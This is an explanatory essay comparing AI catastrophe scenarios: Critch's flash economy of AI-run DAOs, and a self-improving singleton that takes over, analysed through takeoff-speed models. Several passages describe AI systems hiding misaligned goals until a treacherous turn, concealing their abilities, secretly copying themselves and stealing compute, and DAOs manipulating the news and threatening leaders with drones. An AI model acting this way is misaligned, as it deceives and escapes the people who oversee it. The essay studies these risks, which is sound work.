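# Fast multipolar failure compared with fast-takeoff singleton failure

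## What are the two kinds of sudden AI catastrophe?

Writers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence describe two ways people could suddenly lose control of the world. In a fast multipolar failure, many AI-run firms, funds, autonomous organisations and software agents trade and compete with one another until people can no longer steer the result, although none of them controls the rest. In a fast singleton failure, one AI system becomes far more capable than everyone else and takes over. In both cases, "fast" means days to months, which is too little time for governments, courts and regulators to adapt.

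The standard example of a multipolar failure at this speed is the "flash economy", which the AI researcher Andrew Critch described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A network of AI-run organisations, none of which ever rules the others, comes to dominate world production within about a year. People welcome it at first because it provides free houses and food. By the time they agree that it is using up what they need to live, its factories are too well defended, and too necessary to daily life, for anyone to shut them down.

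In the singleton story, an AI system inside one laboratory becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. The improved version is even better at the research, and years of progress happen in weeks or months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, points out that all this could happen before the laboratory sells the system to anyone, so outsiders might see very little of it. The system's goals differ from its makers' goals, and it uses its lead to overpower or outwit everybody else.

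### One actor or many, slow or fast

Critch's March 2021 post opens with a table that treats the number of actors and the speed of events as separate questions. Its columns are "unipolar", for a world with one AI-enabled superpower, and "multipolar", for a world with several. Its rows are slow and fast takeoff, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Critch wrote stories only for the multipolar column and marked the two unipolar cells "not this post", but other writers had already described scenarios that fit them.

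The fast unipolar cell holds the oldest of these stories, nicknamed the "brain in a box", in which one system becomes superintelligent in a world otherwise much like today's. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) reports hearing people attribute this picture to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then dismiss it as very unrealistic. Kokotajlo argues that one project could still win in a slower takeoff, which is the slow unipolar case. The slow multipolar cell holds Critch's "production web", a slower version of the flash economy in which companies automate their management and engineering over several years because those that hold back fall behind.

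| | Unipolar | Multipolar |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Soft takeoff leading to one dominant project | Production web |
| Fast takeoff | Brain in a box | Flash economy |

How fast AI takes off and whether one project comes to dominate are separate questions, but the first can affect the second. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument assumed that a project with a technological lead of a few months to three years had a reasonable chance of keeping it through a soft takeoff. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew that assumption because a lead in clock time shrinks automatically as general progress speeds up. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay one year ahead. The review compares two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows while the time gap stays at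 three seconds, but if most of the acceleration comes from a wind that blows on both cars, the time gap shrinks. Similarly, one project will find it hard to pull away when many share in the progress. This makes a slow unipolar outcome harder to reach than the 2019 argument suggested, though Kokotajlo still thought it possible if, say, 30 percent of the relevant research took place inside a single corporation.

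### Singletons and decisive leads

The word "singleton" has a wider meaning than its use for this catastrophe suggests. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and how territory is divided. A singleton need not involve a machine, since a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify. It could also contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

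According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. This complicates the comparison a little, because the flash economy is itself a coordination problem in which each firm automates because its rivals do. A benign singleton would be one way to solve it. But when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Rivals may overtake a ruinous state today, neighbours may intervene and citizens may leave, but none of this is possible under a singleton.

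To become a singleton by force, an actor first needs a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat all opposition combined. Bostrom, quoted in Kokotajlo's review, describes advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor with this lead might still not take over, because it might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck.

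No one knows how large the lead must be. Readers of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* debated the question in *Superintelligence 7*, a session of an online reading group that Katja Grace ran in 2014. One reader cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men twice defeated millions. Others answered that disease and local rebels were responsible for much of the Spanish success. The same reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first few atom bombs. The reply was that the Soviet Union had already lost much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942 and had recovered.

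Recent writing has not settled whether a lead in AI can become decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the expectation that, past a certain point, the leader can keep its lead indefinitely or even widen it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over rivals who have today's systems but not over rivals who are only slightly behind. The singleton scenario requires a decisive lead, but a flash economy does not, because none of its members has to beat all the others.

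### Three things that can be fast

Researchers disagree on what a takeoff's speed should measure. Sarma and colleagues compare two definitions. Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, which is decades to centuries in a slow takeoff, months to years in a moderate one, and minutes to days in a fast one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A flash economy that takes a year to develop would be moderate by Bostrom's definition, but probably fast by Christiano's, because it grows out of an ordinary economy with no four-year doubling beforehand.

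It helps to ask what exactly is moving quickly.

- Capability speed is how fast the abilities of AI systems grow. For example, the length of the research-like tasks that leading systems can finish on their own had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, on a 2025 measurement that Sarma and colleagues cite.
- Interaction speed is how fast AI-run units act on and react to one another, whatever their level of ability. In an illustration from Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, automated suppliers answer a steelmaker's request for iron ore in seconds, while human sales teams need hours or days.
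- Build-out speed is how fast factories, robots and other physical assets go up. In Critch's story, a factory that makes factories takes about six hours to assemble and then gives rise to five more each day.

Each of these three can occur without the others. Grey and Segerie note that trading algorithms already execute millions of stock trades per second, but nobody considers them superintelligent. Abilities could also advance quickly inside a laboratory while the economy outside hardly changes. Some of the researchers whom Sarma and colleagues survey worry about this combination because outsiders would see so little.

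Physical work may also hold the other speeds back. *Against racing to AGI* cites slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that AI could soon manufacture new weapons fast enough to give anyone a decisive advantage. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) raises a related problem for a fast takeoff through physical inventions. When the remaining tasks are easy, even an agent that acts at random soon finds something productive, and greater intelligence speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.8 in the paper's model. Intelligence brings a large gain only when there are many uncertain hypotheses to sort through, and testing them requires experiments, which take time. This problem leaves purely digital progress largely unaffected, but anyone who predicts that clever software will lead to a planet covered in factories within months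 needs to account for the time spent on testing and building.

The singleton scenario depends mainly on capability speed. In Critch's account, the flash economy depends on all three kinds of speed, but people disagree about whether it could happen without a sudden jump in capability.

### What the machines are trying to do

Whether a takeoff is a disaster depends on what the systems are trying to achieve, as well as on its speed and the number of systems. Clarke and Martin added this variable in September 2021, when they classified seven published takeover scenarios, including the four in the table, by whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what kind of misalignment is at fault. In outer misalignment, people train a system towards the wrong objective, such as maximum output. In inner misalignment, the system picks up a goal in training other than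 the one its trainers set. Clarke and Martin treat the flash economy as an outer failure, and the brain in a box as having both outer and inner versions.

They use "speed" to mean only how quickly capabilities increase, and they read the flash economy as a story in which several systems become superintelligent over a few months. Critch, however, declined to take a position on exactly how fast the story could play out in reality.

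Another notion of alignment is just as important to the comparison. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", and also calls this property intent alignment. The definition concerns the AI's motive, not its competence. An assistant who buys apples, wrongly believing that their employer prefers them to oranges, is still aligned because the assistant meant to buy what the employer liked.

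The term "intent alignment" is slightly ambiguous about whose wishes the AI serves. Explaining it on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano first describes an AI that does what "you" want and, a few sentences later, one that does what "we" want. The difference may be slight when one group oversees one system. It could be very large in an economy of thousands of AI-run units with thousands of owners, since each unit might faithfully serve its owner while the owners' wishes conflict. Intent alignment in the narrow sense, where an AI tries to do what its own user or owner wants, doesn't rule out such conflicts.

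### Why a planner would tell them apart

People preparing for both failures will want to know what they would notice beforehand, how long they could still stop or undo the damage, and which measures would help. They would hope for a warning shot, a limited and visible failure that reveals the larger danger in time to respond. They could stop or undo the damage only before the point of no return, after which people can no longer regain control. Confusing the two failures would do the most harm when choosing remedies, because a safeguard built for one may do nothing against the other.

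If a government requires every AI model to pass a good safety test before release, the test may catch a system that would otherwise try to seize control, but a flash economy could still grow out of models that all passed. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent alone. Inspecting the agents one at a time would not reveal it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same problem as a gap between verifying the safety of each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

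Critch goes further and doubts that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would be enough. Critch compares the situation to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler soon hurries to catch up. Competitive pressure to produce might work the same way, with another firm stepping in wherever one drops out. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that reaches the same result whichever actors carry out its steps.

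A safeguard against one kind of catastrophe can fail against the other. A circuit breaker, which automatically halts activity when some measure passes a limit, might stop runaway trading among AI systems within seconds. But it would do nothing about a system that was improving itself in a laboratory and had not yet made a trade.

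## How does a flash economy get from release to catastrophe?

Critch published the flash-economy story on 31 March 2021 as the last of four versions of the production web. It centres on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on software instead of managers. A DAO holds its own money in a digital currency and pays through "smart contracts", programs that transfer funds automatically once both sides have met the agreed conditions. Critch made up the dates and most of the quantities, and none of them is a forecast.

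### Days 1 to 180: helpful brokers

On day 1 a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a currency called GasCoin. The currency will be worth more if people trade in it heavily, so CoinMart also gives away open-source software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use it to build DAOs. Each DAO searches the web for parties who could profit from doing business together, emails them to arrange a deal and takes a cut in GasCoin. Five DAOs are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60. They look like cheap brokers whose offers anyone can refuse, so nobody has much reason to object. CoinMart could have prevented this by keeping its software private, but it cannot take back code that others have already copied.

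Most DAOs find within a week of starting that better bargaining algorithms would earn them more GasCoin, so they buy computing power from human companies and experiment. By day 90, many can predict very reliably how human institutions, including the stock market, will behave, and can infer private information. Many also run their own AI research programmes, which give them new abilities such as writing software. The companies could refuse to sell computing power to these paying customers, or a regulator could forbid the sales, but the regulator would be acting against a few dozen small brokers that had harmed nobody.

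One DAO secretly sets up and runs anonymous news sites. Between days 90 and 100, some DAO-run sites begin to selectively leak true information about existing companies to make them more willing to deal with DAOs. Other DAOs copy the tactic between days 120 and 180. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company, and the companies and their customers receive many free goods and services. Most people do not notice how much of the economy now depends on deals that DAOs arrange. In Critch's story, only well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers can see it. They could still raise the alarm, but the executives' own firms are profiting, and the agencies do not coordinate in time.

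Within the first six months, several DAOs hire mining and construction companies to supply raw materials and build large, well-defended facilities. Others pay manufacturers to make industrial machines, most of which the DAOs designed themselves. Human contractors could still turn down the work and local authorities could refuse permits, but they would lose good business to a competitor or a neighbouring town.

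### Months 6 to 12: free houses

A DAO that has grown rich on the stock market now buys controlling shares in many of the big real estate companies. It starts building free solar-powered homes, along with robot-run farms that feed people for free.

The story's housing figures are consistent with one another. The project hires about 100,000 carpenters to work in 10,000 teams of ten. With robots to help, each team can finish a house in six hours, so one shift of that length produces the story's 10,000 houses a day. Critch says this is roughly the world's existing rate of urban construction, and cites 3.5 hours as the record for people building a house without robots. Robots then replace the carpenters, who receive generous severance pay, and output reaches 100,000 houses a day by the end of month 12. At four people to a house, that rate of 36.5 million houses a year would house a billion people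 in about seven years. These calculations assume that land and building materials never run short.

Even so, few people would have a free house by the end of the first year. If output rises steadily from 10,000 to 100,000 houses a day over six months, the project completes about ten million, enough for forty million people, or half a percent of humanity. In the story, almost everyone is delighted by then, so most of the goodwill must come from something other than free houses. Some comes from free food and cheaper housing. Homeowners, who might resent the fall in prices, receive free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to keep them from demanding regulation. Almost everyone reads news that DAOs have selected to make the new economy look good, and some religious leaders call it a miracle.

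Governments could still step in, and some officials are worried. Critch contrasts the situation with a pandemic, where the harm is obvious. A politician who moved against the DAOs would be taking away free homes and food because of a danger voters could not see.

### Year two: self-copying factories

So far the DAOs have got what they want by paying people and influencing what they read. At the start of year two they also use threats. A news site announces that a DAO has persuaded every nuclear-armed country to give up its nuclear weapons, after threatening some of the leaders with lethal drones. The public celebrates, but the governments that might have fought the DAOs have lost their most powerful weapons.

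Three DAOs, including the one that builds houses, then begin to cover the Earth with factories that mine and manufacture materials for more factories. One expands faster than the others. To avoid conflict, the three agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own in case of a later war. Over the following months, people come to agree that the DAO economy is destroying farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but they can no longer stop it.

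By then people also depend on it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies large-scale risks from AI and retells the slower production web story, compares this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants eventually lose the ability to digest anything else and spend their lives protecting the trees. A population that had lived on free food from robot farms might likewise find it very hard to switch the robots off.

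### Why stopping one DAO would not help

The story would probably have ended the same way if any one of these DAOs had never existed, which is what makes it a robust agent-agnostic process. Critch illustrates "agent-agnostic" with a group going to a restaurant, where people change places and whoever is in front chooses the route. He adds that talking the whole group out of going can be easier than keeping one person away.

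Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, explained in a comment under the name tkgilbert that in such a process, roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome better than the choices of particular agents do. Anyone predicting the outcome should therefore ask whether the market has monopolies, unions and independent regulators before studying any single firm.

Critch describes three slower versions of the production web. In one, companies automate their managers before their engineers, and in another they automate their engineers first. In the third, some banks automate themselves to keep up instead of losing their customers to digital currencies. Governments in that version also demand detailed reports from companies, until countries with looser rules start to boom and stricter ones have to relax theirs or fall behind. People lose control in all three versions, but because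 Critch wrote them all, their shared ending only illustrates the idea and is not evidence that real economies would behave this way.

Competitive pressure to produce drives every version. Critch describes it as a control loop, a mechanism that keeps pushing a system back on course, because faster producers win business and slower ones disappear. Critch and Russell distinguish two ways this pressure works. A company can act faster by automating its own decisions, and faster still by trading with other automated companies, which reply sooner than people do. Automated companies therefore come to prefer one another as partners, until a group of them in mining, construction, power and freight can supply everything the group needs. After that, neither making nor selling goods gives these companies any reason to protect people.

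The news sites in the flash economy spread in a similar way. One DAO tries the tactic, it brings in business, and within months others are using it. Shutting down the first DAO on day 100 would have removed one user, but others had good reason to discover the method themselves. Critch recommends giving each system strong preferences against harming humanity and also reducing the pressure on all of them. Researchers disagree about whether aligning each DAO with its owner would have been enough.

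The weakest part of this argument may be its assumption about how efficient companies are. One reviewer of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells everyone they mentor to study the post, but still objected that large parts of Critch's economy always make the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and their customers may rebel. The reviewer thought more detailed scenarios could address most of this. But the objection is serious for the flash economy, where almost every major company has to accept a new kind of business partner within five months.

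Critch's post also describes a "flash war", in which two countries threaten each other with automatic retaliation and a malfunction in one country's attack detector starts a conflict that kills everyone.

### Would a single ruler build the factories too?

Critch accepts that a singleton could cover the planet with self-copying factories, but thinks this is more likely when many units compete. Competition favours the units that produce most quickly, because they have more to trade and are harder to defeat. A singleton has no rival to outproduce, so it would need some other reason to expand at full speed, though it might well have one. If its goal were maximum output, for example, it would build the factories even without competition.

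*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year if it reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half and left the rest for people. After five years the first economy would be 32 times its original size and the second 8 times, so the pressure to reinvest could be strong. Binder therefore expects countries and companies to reinvest most of what their machines produce. If one place banned the factories, they would move elsewhere, and the places that allowed them would grow much richer.

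The agreement to divide the Earth is harder to explain. The three DAOs bargain well enough to share out the planet peacefully, yet they race to expand inside their own sectors. Critch gives no reason in the story why they couldn't also have agreed to slow down.

### How fast could the factories multiply?

If each factory adds five more a day and the old ones keep running, the total multiplies by six each day, so one factory becomes 6 after one day, 36 after two and 6ⁿ after n days. The total passes a million in about eight days, going from 279,936 after seven days to 1,679,616 after eight. In Critch's scenario, each factory shuts down when its resources run out, but this makes little difference. Even if every factory closed after one day and left only its five successors, there would be more than a million by day nine.

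This calculation assumes that every new factory immediately has the land, materials and energy it needs. If each one occupied a square kilometre, they would cover the Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land during the eleventh day. Critch describes the expansion as taking months, so even in the story the factories cannot keep multiplying by six each day for long.

Assembling a whole factory in six hours is another demanding assumption. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, which estimates how quickly an automated economy could reproduce itself, shows that construction delays dominate when growth is fast. If a factory took a week to build, sustaining sixfold daily growth would require about 280,000 factories under construction for every finished one. Even if robots work around the clock, concrete needs time to harden and furnace linings need time to cure.

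Estimated growth for a whole economy is far slower than in the story. Binder estimates a doubling time of one year, using US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 and assuming that machines do all the work with no new technology. *Going Faster* shortens this to between four and eight months by removing offices and other things that only human workers need, using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and reviving older production methods that needed less machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* allows for decades of engineering advances, but estimates only how quickly a solar power system could produce enough energy to copy itself. Its shortest doubling times are between about ten days and a month. The rest of the economy might well take longer, since robots and computer chips have more complicated supply chains.

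| Source of the growth rate | Time to double | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Critch's self-copying factories | About 9 hours | About 8 days |
| *Cheap Power*, energy limit only | 10 days to a month | About 7 to 20 months |
| *Going Faster*, existing or past methods | 4 to 8 months | About 7 to 13 years |
| Binder, US methods of 2017 | About a year | About 20 years |

The story's factories thus multiply about 25 times faster than the most optimistic of these limits. They might sustain that rate briefly by assembling stockpiled parts, but an economy that has to make its own steel, chips and power could not. Slower factories would delay the destruction of farmland, water and air, perhaps by years, but would not change the first 150 days, when the DAOs gain influence through bargaining and news. Whether the DAOs could become that capable so quickly without a fast takeoff is a separate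 question.

### Earlier versions of the story

The idea of an economy that no longer needs people is much older than Critch's post. In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac", published in 1955, a network of automatic factories keeps delivering goods after a war, and the survivors cannot persuade it to stop before it uses up the planet's resources. They start a fight between neighbouring factories over rare materials, but then discover a ruined factory sending out metal seeds that will grow into miniature factories.

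In the Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade indefinitely and fill the universe with steel and robots that nobody wanted. Alexander thought such a loop would form only by accident, because the first companies have to sell to people and later ones have to sell to companies that do. That accident is easier to imagine in Critch and Russell's account, where automated companies could close the loop just by preferring fast partners.

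Alexander, however, did not expect an ascended economy, because he thought superintelligence was too unstable and would probably "explode while still in the lab" before anyone could build an economy around it.

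## How would one self-improving system take over, and could it emerge from many?

Alexander's expectation that an intelligence explosion would happen inside a laboratory goes back to an argument from the 1950s and 1960s. As 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* recounts, Alan Turing and I. J. Good saw that an AI able to help with AI research would speed up the research that improves it. In 1965 Good wrote that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual task would be the last invention they would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the singleton catastrophe, that condition is not met.

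Bostrom's *Superintelligence* turned this argument into a full account of a takeover. It begins when AI systems take over the research inside one laboratory. A system whose goals differ from its makers' hides the difference while they can still switch it off, then acts on its own goals once it has a decisive strategic advantage.

### AI systems that do AI research

The first step is well under way. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, speeding up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

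Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on the open research problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

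Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and its researchers in choosing what to work on. It looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which knew how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to what the researcher had done 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The increase suggests that the gap is closing, but the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had gone wrong.

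### When does each improvement come faster than the last?

AI that improves AI does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, because good ideas get harder to find and better AI researchers may only just make up for this. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, measure the balance between these two effects with r, the number of times AI software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

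Let A be the quality of the software and R the total research done so far, so that

A = Rʳ

Suppose AI now does all the research, and the speed of research is proportional to A. Total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double A, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But each doubling of A also doubles the speed of research, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

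If r is 2, this factor is about 0.71. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four take 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 and 1.5 months, and an endless series would take only about 20 months in total (6 ÷ 0.29). If r is 0.7, the factor is 1.35 and each doubling takes longer than the last.

| r | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months |
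| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 3 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 27 years |

No real software could double infinitely many times in 20 months. Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 as the software nears physical limits, which would make the explosion only the steep part of an S-shaped curve. They give human population as an example of growth that accelerated for a long time. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because a larger population produced more ideas for feeding people.

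The table also shows that r above 1 is not enough for a fast takeoff. When r is 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes three years, which might give governments time to react. A takeover within months requires a higher r, a shorter first doubling, or a system that becomes dangerous after only a few doublings.

### What is r, and can chips hold it down?

The best estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and a second range of 0.5 to 2 that accounts for limited computing power. They put the chance that better software alone could keep progress accelerating at about 50 percent. They are more confident about two slower feedback loops, giving 65 percent for AI that designs better chips and 80 percent for AI and robots that build more of them. But those loops depend on chip designers and factories around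 the world, so a single laboratory would find it much harder to keep them to itself. A secret takeover therefore depends mostly on the software.

Ho and Whitfill, of the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated r in two ways. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates were above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, all with wide uncertainty. They then looked at OpenAI's own research between 2022 and 2025. Spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at about 0.85 and software efficiency at about 1.1. They gave computing two thirds of the weight, so total research input grew at about 1.15 a year, which makes r roughly 0.96.

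Counting papers is a poor way to measure work inside companies, and counting OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out the academic research that the company draws on. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academia would raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly. They also had to assume that software improved at a steady rate.

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and a laboratory that copies its AI researchers still has the same data centres. If computing has two thirds of the weight in research and the number of chips stays fixed, only a third of the feedback remains. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates of r by three, which puts them all below 1. For OpenAI, r drops to about 0.32, and each doubling takes more than four times as long as the one before.

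A stricter version of the objection sets an absolute limit on how much software progress could speed up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula economists use for complementary inputs, here labour and computing, in which ρ measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. With equal weight on the two inputs, the limit is (1/2)^(1/ρ), or 2⁵ = 32.

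One reply is that a thirtyfold speedup would still be very fast. One month would bring two and a half years of progress at the old pace, although progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. Another reply is that the limit depends on where the calculation starts. For a world with today's chips but only one slow researcher, the same formula implies that adding researchers could never speed up progress more than thirtyfold, which seems far too low. A third is that researchers with plenty of time could design their experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them.

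The argument probably depends on how large the experiments have to be. Ho and Whitfill describe a 2025 study in which Whitfill and Wu found that labour could readily replace computing if small experiments were enough. If experiments had to be nearly as big as the training of a leading model, however, adding more of one helped very little without more of the other. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers different computing budgets at random and comparing how many improvements they find. Until someone does this, nobody can rule out an r above or below 1.

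### How much faster is AI research already?

AI could also greatly speed up research before it can do all of it. 80,000 Hours put the boost to researchers' productivity at perhaps 3 to 30 percent, but evidence from 2026 suggests a much larger one. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, which evaluates AI models, used a standard economic model to estimate how this might affect research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI speeds up nothing else, their output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

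Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. If AI also writes longer code to do the same job, the true figure could be close to 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis. The median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff was about 4, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

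Doubling researchers' output does not double AI progress. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that physicists thinking twice as fast would not have finished the atomic bomb in half the time. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up is the researchers' speed-up to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing to the power 0.45. If computing stays the same, researchers who work 2.8 times faster speed up progress 1.8 times, and doubling progress requires them to work about 3.5 times faster.

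Anthropic once estimated that doubling its overall progress in this way would take roughly ten times the boost it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this estimate is far too high, because researchers working 40 times faster would much more than double progress. Greenblatt's rule predicts that they would multiply it by 7.6. The disagreement matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of progress. If the company overestimates how much help a doubling requires, it could cross the threshold without noticing.

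METR has since made a more direct estimate from evidence inside Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI may account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold, but said in a November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

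None of this shows that r is above 1. A laboratory that gives its researchers much better tools will speed up for a while even if r is 0.7. Showing that r is above 1 would require finding that successive doublings were getting shorter without more chips, but Kwa estimates that computing grows about threefold a year. METR's report does provide some support for a high r. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

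Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. The model with r assumes that AI does all the research, so it would start to apply at about that point.

### Hidden aims, then sudden action

A system with a large lead is dangerous only if its goals differ from its makers' goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that current methods are likely to produce such goals. Developers train their systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they cannot choose a system's goals precisely or easily check which goals it has acquired.

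Such a system would have good reason to behave well at first. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical model called Alex that understands how its developers train and test it. While people are in control, Alex earns the most reward by appearing safe at all times, whatever it would do with more power. The developers can therefore learn little from its good behaviour about how it would act once they could no longer stop it. Bostrom calls the moment when such a system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

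Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in 2021 about how much the world would see before a takeover. Yudkowsky thinks an AI's behavior could change abruptly even if its abilities grow smoothly. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has a strong reason to wait, because its operators would probably catch it. It might need only a couple of hours of further progress to become confident that it can hide everything, and then it can act.

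In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory lets an AI improve its own successor, then gives the successor ten times as much computing power. The successor is now capable enough to realise that it should hide its abilities. It secretly builds another version of itself elsewhere on the internet, steals computing power and runs experiments until it is superintelligent. Yudkowsky presents this as one path among several. Yudkowsky thought the economy would most likely grow at an ordinary rate until everyone suddenly died.

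Christiano finds this unlikely because, before any AI is powerful enough to take over the world, slightly weaker ones should already be transforming the economy. The stronger AI would then have to overcome rivals nearly as strong as itself. Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. Christiano replies that chimpanzees have so little effect because evolution did not select them for usefulness, whereas AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can.

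The evidence from Anthropic fits Christiano's view somewhat better, since AI is visibly changing AI research well before any takeover. But Yudkowsky never denied that there would be earlier systems of some kind. They disagree about whether a small further improvement could turn a useful system into an unstoppable one, and steady progress so far cannot rule that out.

### How one project could pull ahead of many

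A singleton could also emerge from a world with many competing AI projects. Kokotajlo argued for this in 2019 by analogy with the Industrial Revolution, when a lead of 30 years was often overwhelming because a single warship of a new type could defeat whole fleets of an older one. If AI makes progress 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years should be equally decisive, and if it makes progress 100 times faster, about 4 months should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that size, and one that kept its discoveries secret might stay ahead for a few years.

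Kokotajlo later found a large flaw, which is that such a lead shrinks as everyone speeds up. If progress becomes ten times faster, a company that was three years ahead is then less than four months ahead. To win, it must increase its stock of secret ideas tenfold while its rivals speed up too.

Whether it can do so depends partly on r. Suppose two laboratories follow the r = 2 curve in the table three months apart and share nothing. The leader's software is 1.3 times as good as its rival's at the start, 1.8 times as good after 12 months, 4.9 times after 18 months, and about 50 times after 20 months, even though its lead is still three months. If r is 0.7 instead, the ratio for a three-month lead falls from 1.6 to 1.2 over 18 months.

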